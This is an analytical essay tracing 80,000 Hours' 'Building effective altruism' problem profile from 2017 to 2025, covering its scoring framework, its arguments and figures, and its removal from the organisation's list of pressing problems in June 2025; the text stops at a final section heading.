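# 80,000 Hours' "Building effective altruism" problem profile, 2017 to 2025

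## What was the profile, and how did 80,000 Hours compare problems?

*Building effective altruism* is an article by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reason to find how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. The term also refers to the community around that project. The article argues that spreading these ideas and growing the community is one of the most pressing things to work on. It belongs to a series of problem profiles, each of which assesses one world problem and explains how to work on it. The topic was on 80,000 Hours' public list of such problems by 2016. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains that 80,000 Hours took it off the list in June 2025, along with two other "meta" problems, but left the article online. "Meta"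 is 80,000 Hours' label for work that improves our ability to solve other problems.

### The publisher and its stake

80,000 Hours began in Oxford in 2011 and takes its name from the rough number of hours in a working life. In *80,000 Hours*, the book version of its career guide, Todd (2017) describes it as an independent nonprofit that grew out of a student society, researches career choice, and gives advice online and in person. Benjamin Todd co-founded it and was its chief executive at the time. It was still small when it began to publish numerical comparisons of world problems. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported costs of about £250,000 for the year and about four full-time staff. It measured its success in "plan changes", cases in which someone altered their career plans because of its advice, and recorded about 1,400 of them in 2016.

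80,000 Hours described growing the effective altruism community as a major aim, and movement building made up a good part of the career plan changes it valued most. It gave its highest impact rating to 32 plan changes from 2015 and 2016. Of these, 16 were moves to effective altruism organisations, three involved running student groups, and two were moves into AI safety research.

80,000 Hours had an interest in how pressing movement building was judged to be, and it admitted this. In the profile, it tells readers that it considers itself an effective altruist organisation and that they should take the article with a grain of salt, though it adds that not working on a problem it thought pressing would be hypocritical. It recommends three employers in the field, including itself and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the leading organisation for growing the movement. 80,000 Hours called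 CEA its parent charity in 2014. CEA still did most of its operations work in 2016, and 80,000 Hours budgeted a £34,300 contribution to CEA for 2017, the year Todd's book used the word "independent". 80,000 Hours did not announce until May 2025 that it had completed its spin-out from Effective Ventures, the later name of that legal parent.

### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

Someone choosing between problems wants to know how much good one more worker or dollar would do in each. This is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three quantities that one can at least guess at separately. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the original scheme, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

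Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already gets: where little money goes in, one more dollar is a larger proportional increase. Multiplying the three gives back the quantity of interest:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

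The brackets on the right are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order, and their middle terms cancel.

These quantities differ enormously between problems. For example, about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to ending factory farming. 80,000 Hours therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, adding the three scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

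Two invented problems show how this works, with scores from the 80,000 Hours rubric in brackets.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of healthy life saved annually by solving it | 10 million (10) | 1 million (8) |
| Current annual spending | $1 billion (4) | $10 million (8) |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 10% (6) | 10% (6) |
| Total score | 20 | 22 |

Dividing the cost by the healthy years saved gives the same result. Doubling the effort on A costs another $1 billion and saves a million healthy years, at $1,000 each. Doubling it on B costs another $10 million and saves 100,000, at $100 each. B is a tenth of the size of A but gets a hundredth of the money, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good there, as a two-point lead indicates.

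80,000 Hours would still consider this pair close. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, which nominally represents a hundredfold difference in effectiveness. Some of its scores implied that working on one problem was 10,000 times more effective than working on another, but it did not believe the differences were that large. It treats the totals as one input to an overall judgement.

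Scale is the part of the scheme that depends most on judgement. The rubric measures it in several ways, and reducing the risk of human extinction by 1% earns the same 14 points as saving a billion years of healthy life annually. 80,000 Hours calls the exchange rates between these measures extremely uncertain and does not fully explain how it chose them. It also takes a longtermist view, on which a problem's scale depends mostly on how much it matters for future generations. When a problem registers on several measures, the one with the largest effect determines the score, so a plausible link to extinction can outweigh almost anything else.

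Movement building fits this scheme awkwardly because it does not directly reduce a harm such as deaths. 80,000 Hours allows for such cases by including instrumental value in scale, and gives building a movement around a set of issues as an example. The scale score therefore depends on a forecast of what the movement will do, and so on a view of which other problems matter.

### The case for movement building in 2014

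80,000 Hours had rated movement building highly before it had any of this machinery. In *Which cause is most effective?* (2014), published that January, it listed eleven causes and gave each a mark from 1 to 5 for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, the forerunners of scale, solvability and neglectedness. These were the top six:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
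| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The marks only show how causes compare on a single factor. 80,000 Hours warned that they "do not correspond to any scale", so readers cannot add them up or compare them with the later logarithmic scores. The order of the list supports this, since a simple sum would put factory farming above research policy.

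80,000 Hours gave promoting effective altruism a 5 for importance because it saw the work as a "flexible multiplier on the next most high-priority cause". It reasoned that a person who persuades others to do good effectively gets more done than they could alone, and that the people they persuade can move to whichever cause looks best later. This flexibility mattered because 80,000 Hours expected its view of the best causes to change a great deal. It also thought that work in such a new area would teach people a lot about whether the approach was any good. It gave the area a 5 for uncrowdedness because the area was so new that many of the good opportunities were still open.

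As evidence for the multiplier, 80,000 Hours cited GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least 10% of their income. It wrote that every $1 invested in the two organisations had moved more than $7 to high-priority interventions. This is decent evidence that spending on promotion could pay for itself, but it is an average over past spending at two successful organisations, and the next dollar might have moved much less. 80,000 Hours conceded a related point, that advocacy which worked in the past may stop working, and called it the cause's main weakness. The same article also gives GiveWell as an example of prioritisation research, the other cause at the top of the list, so some of the $7 could equally count in favour of that cause. The figure also measures donations, many of which presumably went to global health, since GiveWell had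 by then identified it as promising for donors. This makes it a weak guide to how well a movement would recruit researchers for some other problem.

AI played a minor part in this comparison. It came under global catastrophic risks, alongside pandemics, asteroids and nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours thought some of the largest risks might come from new technologies, a view it described as "unusual". Its three examples were synthetic biology, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Global catastrophic risks scored low on tractability because 80,000 Hours was unsure what would help. Research into the dangers of synthetic biology, for instance, might speed up the discovery of a dangerous use for it. 80,000 Hours was also unsure whether tackling the risks directly was the best way to benefit the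 long-run future. At this point, it said it preferred prioritisation research and movement building, or "general capacity-building through promoting effective altruism".

80,000 Hours also sketched how the top of its list might change for people who disagreed with it about one thing, such as the moral weight of future generations or how far to trust common sense. Promoting effective altruism came first in three of these seven alternative lists and second in the other four. It dropped to fourth only for a reader who disagreed on several points at once. Global catastrophic risks appeared near the top of only two of the seven lists. Promoting effective altruism ranked consistently high partly because it was seen as a multiplier on work in other causes, which keeps its value whatever the next best cause turns out to be. The rankings may also partly reflect the views of the people who drew up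 the lists. For example, they expected a risk-averse reader to rate advocacy lower, but still put promoting effective altruism, which is a form of advocacy, at the top of that reader's list.

They said they had arrived at the marks by "intuitively applying the framework" and then discussing the results with a research team at CEA, their parent charity. They also acknowledged a conflict of interest, writing that "it's in our interests to say this is a high-priority cause". Their defence was that they had set up 80,000 Hours because they already believed this, which explains where the belief came from but gives an outsider no independent reason to share it. They thought the greater danger was that they might later cling to the view because of the work they had already put in. The sentence giving this warning mistakenly names prioritisation research, apparently because someone copied it from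 the entry above. The same mistake appears in *Promoting effective altruism*, a separate 80,000 Hours page that repeats the reasons without the marks and now refers readers to the problem profile.

### The 2016 list

At the end of 2016, 80,000 Hours reported that it had written nine problem profiles that year and had published "the first quantitative framework for comparing problem areas" with a policy research group called the Global Priorities Project. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site on the movement's ideas, the result was a list of ten areas with risks from AI at the top and developing-world health at the bottom. 80,000 Hours concluded that AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than developing-world health, a gap of more than six points on its scale.

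AI risk had thus overtaken movement building, partly because 80,000 Hours had changed its view of AI. By 2015 it already thought the shortage of technical AI safety researchers was among the community's most pressing, and it had since found some 50 people who wanted to enter the field. Some of the rise may also come from a change in how the lists grouped problems. In 2014 AI shared an entry with asteroids and early warning systems for natural disasters, but in 2016 it had its own, and 80,000 Hours cautions that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to outscore broad ones.

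The thousandfold figure is less reliable than it looks because the 2016 method rated solvability qualitatively. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *three factor framework for focus area selection*, the method treated the value of work on a problem as the product of three factors and added up their logarithmic scores. Adding a qualitative rating to the other two scores treated a rough impression as the logarithm of something measurable. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours announced a fix that redefined solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. 80,000 Hours said that this made the model "mathematically clean", but granted that assigning the scores remained difficult.

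Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, liked the 80,000 Hours table but ranked problems differently. In *Best problems to work on?*, he plotted the table in three dimensions, one for each factor. Among threats to humanity's survival, he ranked AI third, behind nuclear war and biotechnology, but said it might come first for research groups like his own.

In 2016, 80,000 Hours sorted its ten areas into two groups. It "recommended" risks from AI, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research, and only "sometimes recommended" the other seven. Promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research had been joint first in 2014, but now ranked below AI.

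## What did the profile argue, and what changed between its versions?

The full case for movement building appeared a few months after the 2016 list. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* shows that Roman Duda published the profile in March 2017 and that it has had one update, in July 2020. 80,000 Hours gives the exact dates, 20 March 2017 and 31 July 2020, alongside an audio version. An online bibliography dates the profile 20 March 2018, but the year is probably a mistake, since the day and month match. The 2017 date also fits the *EA Newsletter* (2017) of 2 March, which said that 80,000 Hours was drafting several profiles.

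### How old is the text?

Most of the 2017 wording remains unchecked. The English text is the same in copies from September 2025 and August 2026. Parts of it must be later than 2017, since it uses 2019 budgets and a 2019 community survey. These figures probably came in with the July 2020 update, because the summary that contains them appears in 80,000 Hours' feed among posts from mid-2020, a little below *Why I’ve come to think global priorities research is more important than I thought*.

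A few passages look older. One is the claim that by 2014, members of Giving What We Can had given more than $6 to effective charities for every $1 the organisation had spent. The Spanish translation, Duda's *Construyendo el altruismo eficaz* (2017), links this claim to a copy of its source that the Internet Archive saved on 20 March 2017, the day the profile came out. Another is the claim that Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their proceeds to charity, had raised over $200 million "in under two years". This fits 2017 better than 2020, because 80,000 Hours was calling Founders Pledge a new organisation in November 2015.

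80,000 Hours also made small edits that it did not list as updates. Some links in the translation date from October 2022, so the translator probably worked from a version of the page from then or later. The translation describes CEA as "our parent organisation" and links to an explanation of how 80,000 Hours tries to score problems numerically. Both were gone from the original page by September 2025. The description of CEA was no longer true by then, since 80,000 Hours left its parent organisations on 1 April 2025, according to its *Financial accounts*. The translation is imperfect evidence, because 80,000 Hours warns in *Translations of our content* that translations may lag behind the originals.

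The title also appears to have changed. The profile is now called *Building effective altruism*, but its web address and most of its text still use "promoting". The new title was in the 80,000 Hours site menu by April 2024, but the date of the change is unclear. The text does not reflect the profile's removal from the list in June 2025. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours still told readers of the page that this was "among the most pressing problems to work on".

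### From differences in effect to a multiplier

Duda starts with the point that attempts to help others differ greatly in their effects. His first example is Scared Straight, which takes young offenders into prisons to show them where they are heading. Several studies found that it increases crime, and the Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimated that each $1 spent on it causes more than $200 of harm. More often, programmes simply achieve little. Of the education programmes that the US Institute of Education Sciences evaluated, 90% had weak effects or none.

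Programmes that work also vary a lot in how much they achieve for the same money. A year of pre-kindergarten in the United States costs $6,400 to $8,000 per child. 80,000 Hours writes that a donor could use the same money to save a child's life with bed nets, treat 6,000 children for intestinal worms, or give about 30 people twice their usual income for a year. Among HIV programmes, $1,000 buys one extra year of healthy life if spent on antiretroviral drugs and 27 if spent on educating high-risk groups.

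These comparisons are rough. 80,000 Hours concedes in a footnote that the source for the HIV figures contains errors, and that regression to the mean probably exaggerates some of the gaps. The programmes with the best measured results tend to be ones whose results were overestimated. The bed net figures are also inconsistent. Near the top, the page puts the cost of saving a life below $2,000, and at that price the pre-kindergarten money would save at least three lives. But the argument doesn't depend on exact ratios. If good programmes differ even fivefold in cost-effectiveness, redirecting someone's money can do more than persuading them to give twice as much.

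This makes persuasion attractive. Someone who pledges 10% of their income to effective charities and gets a friend to do the same does about twice as much good as they would by pledging alone. 80,000 Hours says it chose its own work for this reason, hoping to help hundreds of people into high-impact careers instead of its staff each taking up one. It concludes that whatever the best action is, getting more people to take it is "always even more effective".

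"Always" seems too strong to me as a reading of the example, because persuading the friend costs nothing there and the first person still gives their own 10%. A person who takes a job in movement building gives up other work. They come out ahead only if:

people they bring in who would not have come anyway × good that each of them does > good they would have done directly

Nobody can observe the first term directly, and pledges are only a partial guide to it. By 2014, members of Giving What We Can had pledged over $1 billion in lifetime donations. By the time of the summary with the 2019 figures, they had given about $125 million. A gap is expected because the pledges run for a whole career, but members had not yet given most of the money they pledged.

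There is also a limit to how many people can usefully follow this advice. *Building an Effective Altruism Community*, a similar profile on the movement's introductory website, addresses the worry that a community in which everyone recruits would never help anybody. It responds that the case for community building holds only at the margin, for the next dollar or worker, and that at some point money is better spent on other things. It also includes an argument that counts against outreach: direct work may be one of the best ways to build a movement, because people join when they see results.

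### Flexibility

The multiplier would apply to any cause that can recruit people. Duda argues that effective altruism is different because its members are willing to change cause. Nobody knows which problems will be most pressing in future, so a person who commits to one today will probably turn out to have chosen the wrong one. Giving What We Can asks its members to support whichever charities are most effective, so their donations should change as new evidence comes in.

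The argument depends on people actually switching causes. 80,000 Hours says only that donations will respond to evidence "at least in part", and it gives no figures on how many members have changed cause. Careers are presumably harder to redirect than donations, since someone with ten years' training in one field loses much of the value of that training by leaving.

80,000 Hours also accepts that people can stay flexible in other ways, for example by saving money to donate later or doing more research into priorities. They could also work on something useful in many possible futures, such as reducing conflict between great powers or improving how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours thinks efforts to improve democracy and international cooperation already get a lot of attention, but that collective decision-making and academic research are more neglected and might suit some people better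 than movement building.

*Building an Effective Altruism Community* adds a reason that does not depend on anyone changing their mind. Suppose Alice cares most about poverty and Bob about animal welfare, and each has $100 to give. Each thinks a dollar spent on the community helps their own cause 60% as much as a dollar spent on it directly. If both give directly, each cause gets $100 worth of help, but if both give to the community, each gets 60% of $200, or $120 worth. Both do better by cooperating, although either would do better still by giving directly while the other gave to the community. The mutual gain disappears if the community helps one cause much more than the other. At 60% for poverty and 40% for animals, Bob's cause would get only $80 worth.

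### What the estimates imply

80,000 Hours measures the possible benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. 80,000 Hours thinks the community could plausibly save 100 million to 1 billion QALYs a year eventually, by moving $10 billion to $100 billion a year to much more effective projects. Alternatively, the community might do as much good as reducing the risk of human extinction by 1% to 10%. 80,000 Hours puts current spending at $10 million to $100 million a year and guesses that doubling it would take the community about 10% of the way to its full potential. It calls its estimates of the benefits "extremely rough and uncertain".

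The two estimates of benefit, one in extinction risk and one in QALYs, don't match. At the rubric's conversion rate, the extinction estimate is ten times the QALY estimate at both ends of the range, and its low end equals the QALY estimate's high end. Since the larger effect sets the score, the score would depend on the extinction estimate, and the profile doesn't show how that estimate was derived.

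80,000 Hours does not give a cost per QALY, but its figures imply one. Doubling a budget of $25 million costs another $25 million a year, and a tenth of the potential is 10 million to 100 million QALYs a year:

$25 million ÷ 100 million QALYs = $0.25 per QALY

$25 million ÷ 10 million QALYs = $2.50 per QALY

For comparison, the HIV education programme costs about $37 per year of healthy life, so movement building would be roughly 15 to 150 times as cost-effective. The result moves a good deal with the assumptions:

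| Assumption | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| $25 million budget, doubling achieves 10% | $0.25 to $2.50 |
| $10 million budget | $0.10 to $1 |
| $100 million budget | $1 to $10 |
| $25 million budget, doubling achieves only 1% | $2.50 to $25 |
| $25 million budget, counting the money moved as a cost | about $100 |

In the last row, a tenth of the potential means moving $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and at both ends of the range that money buys a QALY for $100. The lower figures don't count this money as a cost. That is reasonable if donors would otherwise have spent it on things that did almost no good, but too generous if they would have spent it fairly well.

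The sum also assumes that an extra $25 million a year would move $40 to $400 for every dollar spent. The recorded ratios are lower. Giving What We Can's figure was $6, although that leaves out future donations, and *Building an Effective Altruism Community* cites a less cautious estimate of up to $104. The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving, reports in its *2019 Annual Report* (2020) that it moved $13.50 for each dollar of its expenses, or about $6.90 without one foundation's contribution. These are averages for small organisations, and a large movement might do better by influencing governments or very rich donors. But the estimate requires the movement to do much better than it had so far, and it would produce the benefits only "eventually", while the costs come now.

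### The $25 million budget

80,000 Hours argues that building effective altruism is neglected because few people work on it. It says that the term "effective altruism" dates only from 2012, and that organisations aligned with the movement have about 500 staff, many of whom do not work on growing it. It compares their combined budget to that of the Federalist Society, a single American nonprofit that promotes conservative legal practice.

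GiveWell accounts for half of that budget, but its figure is wrong. The profile's table estimates GiveWell's 2019 budget at $12.4 million. According to GiveWell (2020), it raised that amount in unrestricted funding in 2018, and its operating expenses in 2019 were $5.9 million. The table below, in millions of dollars, corrects this and adds the 2016 budgets from *Building an Effective Altruism Community*.

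| Organisation | 2016 | 2019, as in the profile | 2019, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 0.30 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 1.60 | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | 0.31 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| GiveWell (with Open Philanthropy in 2016) | 5.50 | 12.40 | 5.90 |
| The Life You Can Save | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Total | 8.01 | 24.61 | 18.11 |

80,000 Hours labels $984,708 as a 2015 figure for The Life You Can Save, but the charity spent that amount in 2019. Its 2015 expenses were $281,242, according to the charity's *Annual Report 2018* (2019).

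80,000 Hours says its total is too high, because these organisations also spend a lot on research and other programmes. This is especially true of a charity evaluator like GiveWell. But the table leaves out any spending by local groups and by Founders Pledge, one of the three employers the profile recommends in this field.

None of this changes the neglectedness rating much. Without GiveWell, the total is about $12 million, still within the range of $10 million to $100 million, and halving a budget adds only 0.6 points to the score. I would worry more about the growth, because an argument from neglect depends on recent numbers more than most arguments do. Excluding GiveWell, spending rose almost fivefold between 2016 and 2019, and the page was still using the 2019 budgets in August 2026.

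### Objections and replies

80,000 Hours gives several reasons not to work on movement building, including that a single problem might be far more pressing or a better subject for advocacy. It gives little space to the possibility that effective altruism's ideas are wrong, saying that many objections rest on misconceptions and referring readers elsewhere for the rest. It takes more seriously the possibility that the community will fail to live up to its ideas. A community that is biased or lacks diverse perspectives might choose the wrong problems, and it might lack the skills to put good ideas into practice. 80,000 Hours doesn't reply to this objection in the profile, which is a real gap, because if the community directs people towards something harmful, recruiting more of them multiplies the harm.

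Promotion might also be premature. The movement's recommendations come mainly from a handful of research groups over about 15 years. Further research could find options many times better, or show that some of the current recommendations are harmful or misguided, in which case a movement that had pushed them aggressively would lose credibility. 80,000 Hours replies that it favours a "high-fidelity" model of growth, which puts the quality of outreach ahead of its speed, and that effective altruism is one of the main ways people enter priorities research. Both replies have some force, but slow, careful growth is hard to combine with a movement that redirects tens of billions of dollars a year, and the estimate of scale depends on the movement reaching that level.

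80,000 Hours became more cautious about whether success could be measured. In *Promoting effective altruism*, first published in August 2014, it said the work seemed tractable partly because there were advocacy opportunities "whose success can be measured", such as getting people to take the Giving What We Can pledge. *Building effective altruism* keeps the 2014 warning that past methods may stop working, but adds that their past success is itself hard to measure. It advises readers to be comfortable with the uncertainty, which may help someone choose a job but doesn't show that the work succeeds. Donors have the same difficulty because GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators do not assess organisations that promote effective altruism.

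80,000 Hours therefore recommends that donors give to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, and discloses that it has received money from this fund. *Building an Effective Altruism Community* answers the charge of self-interest more fully than the profile's remark about hypocrisy does. Someone who wanted power would ask for money to grow their own movement, and so would someone who sincerely believed in it, so a donor can learn little from the request. The paper suggests looking at how open an organisation is about its decisions and how it responds to criticism. That helps a donor judge whether its people are honest, but honest people can still overrate their own work.

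## How did its rank change, and why was it taken off the list?

Building effective altruism was near the top of 80,000 Hours' list when the profile came out in March 2017, and it was still there five years later. By April 2024, 80,000 Hours had put it in a separate category with two similar topics, and in June 2025 the organisation took all three off the list.

| Date | Place of building effective altruism |
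|---|---|
| End of 2016 | One of three "recommended" areas, below risks from AI |
| December 2018 | One of the five problems 80,000 Hours was most focused on |
| April 2022 | Third of four "highest priority areas" |
| April 2024 | Under "Capacity building", apart from the five "top areas" |
| June 2025 | Removed |
| March 2026 | Absent from the main list |

The 2016 and 2022 entries come from ranked lists. The 2018 entry comes from an annual review and the 2024 entry from the website's menu, so they are weaker evidence of what 80,000 Hours thought. The topic's exact rank in 2017 and from 2019 to 2021 is unclear.

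### From the top group to a separate category

In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) named five problems: AI, biological risks, global priorities research (its later name for prioritisation research), building effective altruism, and improving institutional decision-making. It did not say that the order was a ranking. It described the problems as a mixture of issues affecting the long-term future and "meta" strategies for helping. Within these areas, it concentrated on getting people into certain careers, such as AI policy, technical AI safety research and global priorities research.

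By April 2022, 80,000 Hours' *Starter guide* explicitly ranked building effective altruism third among its highest priorities, behind AI and global priorities research and ahead of global catastrophic biological risks (the worst pandemics). Nuclear security, institutional decision-making and extreme climate change made up a second group.

80,000 Hours ranked the areas by its guess at how much one more person could achieve in each, assuming they were equally suited to all of them. The ranking was meant for readers who broadly shared its values. *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities* (Koehler, 2020) pointed out that people differ in talent, experience and temperament, and that the most pressing problem may not be the one where they can do most, so the ranking didn't determine what any particular reader should do.

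The *Starter guide* makes a short case for movement building that repeats the profile's flexibility argument but leaves out the multiplier. 80,000 Hours thought problems were so difficult to compare that it favoured work likely to be useful however the comparisons turned out.

80,000 Hours uses the multiplier argument again in *The world's biggest problems*, a chapter of its career guide that dates from 2023 and has had some later edits. The chapter covers global health, pandemics and AI first. It then presents priorities research, broad improvements such as better government, and promoting effective altruism as ways of "going meta". 80,000 Hours thought such work was usually more neglected, because people prefer concrete opportunities, but that it was harder to tell whether it worked. The chapter also gives newer figures for Giving What We Can, with more than $9 donated for every $1 spent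 on growing it and over $3 billion pledged. The profile still has the 2014 figures of $6 and $1 billion.

By 25 April 2024, the 80,000 Hours site menu listed building effective altruism under "capacity building", between "top areas to work on" and "other promising areas". The other two entries under "capacity building" were global priorities research and improving decision making.

The change looks more like reclassification than demotion. Without the three meta problems, the 2022 ranking was AI, pandemics, nuclear security and climate change. The top areas in 2024 were the same four in the same order, with great power war added before climate change. The three meta problems were now grouped together, although institutional decision-making had been in the second group in 2022 and the other two in the first. 80,000 Hours seems to have grouped them because they were the same kind of problem,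 and the menu doesn't show how pressing it thought they were compared with the top areas.

### How 80,000 Hours set the order

80,000 Hours gave problems numerical scores in its early lists but later dropped the scores. Arden Koehler, its website director, explained why in an undated discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that cites a 2022 survey of the community. She said that 80,000 Hours had not really been basing its views on the rough calculations behind the scores, and that the numbers gave a misleading impression of precision.

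If so, the profile's estimates probably did little to keep movement building near the top, so their weaknesses matter less to the ranking than one might expect. But this also makes it harder for an outsider to tell what the ranking did depend on. The profile doesn't help much, since 80,000 Hours labels its depth "shallow".

Koehler described a fairly informal process in which she surveyed staff and outside advisers about their personal rankings, discussed the results with colleagues, and then decided on the order herself. 80,000 Hours did not publish the surveys, and it had no vote or formula for combining the answers. Koehler was the "point person" for the list, a role 80,000 Hours had formalised only that year, and she expected her views to have an outsized influence. She tried to produce a list that the organisation as a whole could stand behind.

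She also treated the previous list as a starting point, to be revised in light of new information. 80,000 Hours, which had two research staff at the time, often moved a problem up or down in response to surveys, feedback or events without redoing the article about it. This helps explain how the profile's rank could change while its main text stayed as it was in 2020.

Vasco, the forum user who started the discussion, wanted to know whose rankings counted and how much. This mattered because the rankings were influential. In the 2022 survey, 58% of about 3,480 respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism. Vasco suggested using a formal method to combine the advisers' rankings, as forecasters often do, or building a new scoring model from the factors that actually drove 80,000 Hours' views.

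Koehler was unsure that a new model would be the best use of limited research time, and guessed that it would still give a false sense of precision. She said that scale, neglectedness and tractability still substantially drove the rankings. That is compatible with dropping the scores, but it leaves much to judgement. When another forum user, OmariZi, asked why factory farming was less recommended than other problems, 80,000 Hours likewise said that the ranking rested partly on "an overall judgement call".

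Others asked about the choice of advisers. Vasco observed that the six named on the 80,000 Hours website all had close connections to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler replied that there were many more advisers than those six, and that the ideal adviser had relevant expertise and shared 80,000 Hours' values. She said the main obstacle to consulting more experts was finding credible ones who would give their time, and added that people who shared those values tended to be keener to work with 80,000 Hours.

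This is a reasonable way for a small organisation to get advice, but it is less reassuring for building effective altruism, because people with ties to the movement helped judge whether it should grow. They may well have known the most about it, but without the surveys, outsiders cannot check whether advisers with weaker ties ranked the problem lower. Starting from the previous list also meant that earlier judgements still had influence, including those of people who had acknowledged a conflict of interest in 2014.

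### The response to FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, and US prosecutors indicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours had featured him as a positive example of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the money. In May 2023, 80,000 Hours called this a mistake it regretted. It said it had changed its advice by using Bankman-Fried as a negative example, saying more about the dangers of ambition, and toning down its language about doing "the most good".

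80,000 Hours also "slightly reduced" its emphasis on getting involved with the effective altruism community, because the community's historical impact now looked "murkier". It still encouraged people to join and considered itself a member.

80,000 Hours was still considering changes to "our ranking of effective altruism community building and certain other careers". The word "careers" suggests that it meant its list of career paths, which was separate from its list of problems. It had already moved one path, founding a new project, out of its top group. It said this was partly because FTX's collapse had changed the funding available and so many new projects had started recently.

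80,000 Hours does not appear to have announced a decision on community building. In April 2024, its list of ten top career paths still included "Helping build the effective altruism community", in sixth place. The path may have ranked higher before FTX collapsed.

FTX's collapse is not a good explanation for the new category on the problem list either. 80,000 Hours introduced the category between April 2022 and April 2024, and FTX collapsed in that period. But 80,000 Hours moved global priorities research and institutional decision-making at the same time, and the collapse gave it no obvious reason to think less of those areas.

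The collapse matters more to the profile's argument than to its rank, because it was a concrete example of the most serious objection in the profile, that the community might fail to live up to its ideas. Yet 80,000 Hours did not include the profile among the eight articles it listed as having changed most, and has recorded no update to it since July 2020.

### The update of June 2025

80,000 Hours announced the removal of building effective altruism on 26 June 2025, as part of a larger revision of the list. It also removed global priorities research and improving institutional decision-making.

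The first reason 80,000 Hours gave was that it had always been difficult to rank meta problems against the object-level problems they are supposed to help with. To take an invented example, suppose that each person who works on movement building brings two others into pandemic prevention who would not otherwise have joined. Movement building would then score twice as high as pandemic prevention, but its score would depend on pandemic prevention's, so the two are not really rivals in the way that pandemics and climate change are. If the same recruits went into climate change instead, movement building's score would change even though the movement-building work was identical.

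80,000 Hours also said that listing the two kinds together sometimes confused people, and that the meta profiles repeated material from other parts of its site. The April 2024 menu supports the second point in two of the three cases. Building effective altruism and global priorities research each appeared both as a problem and as a career path. For building effective altruism, the problem and the job are much the same. Pandemics also had a matching career path, but its problem profile describes a danger and its career review describes a job that might reduce it.

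80,000 Hours said the removal did not mean it thought meta work was unimportant, and pointed out that its own strategy was meta. It kept the three articles online, directed readers to its career reviews, and continued to advise people who wanted to do this kind of work. In August 2026 the 80,000 Hours site index listed career reviews on effective altruism fieldbuilding, organising a local group, working at effective altruist organisations, and AI safety fieldbuilding.

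### Do the reasons explain the decision?

The reasons are sensible, but they do not explain why 80,000 Hours acted in 2025. It had ranked meta causes together with object-level ones as early as 2014, and had tolerated the awkwardness for more than a decade. By 2018 it was calling movement building a strategy, and it did so again in 2022 while ranking it third among the world's problems.

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours changed its strategy to focus on helping the transition to AGI go well, and it said the June update was in line with this. It said so after summarizing all the changes, so it may not have been referring to the meta problems in particular. Its longer explanation for removing them does not mention AI.

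The stated distinction between meta and object-level problems explains what 80,000 Hours removed better than its AI strategy does. Factory farming, global health and climate change were still on the main list in March 2026, although 80,000 Hours said there that it was no longer actively investigating issues unconnected to the effects of advanced AI. If it had wanted to remove everything unrelated to AI, those three would have been obvious candidates.

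The March 2026 list includes one exception, AI tools that could improve humanity's decisions at critical junctures. The site index has a matching profile called *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. This work would help people deal with other problems, much like improving institutional decision-making, whose profile 80,000 Hours had removed. 80,000 Hours therefore seems to have applied the distinction less strictly where AI was involved. If it could call society's use of AI at a critical moment a problem in its own right, it could say the same about the way governments make decisions.

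The new layout probably mattered as well. When the list had separate categories, 80,000 Hours could put meta problems in their own category and avoid comparing them directly with pandemics or nuclear war. The update replaced those categories with a more unified ranking, so 80,000 Hours once again had to rank each meta problem against the others or leave it out.

The strategy also weakened the flexibility argument, which had been the profile's main selling point in 2022. An organisation that thinks AGI could arrive by 2030, and has chosen to concentrate on it, has less need for people who can switch to something else later. 80,000 Hours did not give this as a reason. It also accepted in the same update that AI progress might plateau or that other issues might prove more pressing, so flexibility still had some value.

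The most likely explanation is that 80,000 Hours reorganised the list because of its AGI strategy, and dropped the meta problems because they had long been hard to rank.

### The profile in 2026

At least six of the 13 entries on the main list in March 2026 were about AI. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its new career guide, ranks risks from advanced AI highest.

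The movement-building profile was still online in August 2026, rated "Recommended" and listed among the problem profiles in the site index. In its summary, 80,000 Hours invites readers to see how the problem compares with others it has considered, but the main list no longer includes that comparison.

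## Did movement building come to be justified as a way to get people working on AI risk?

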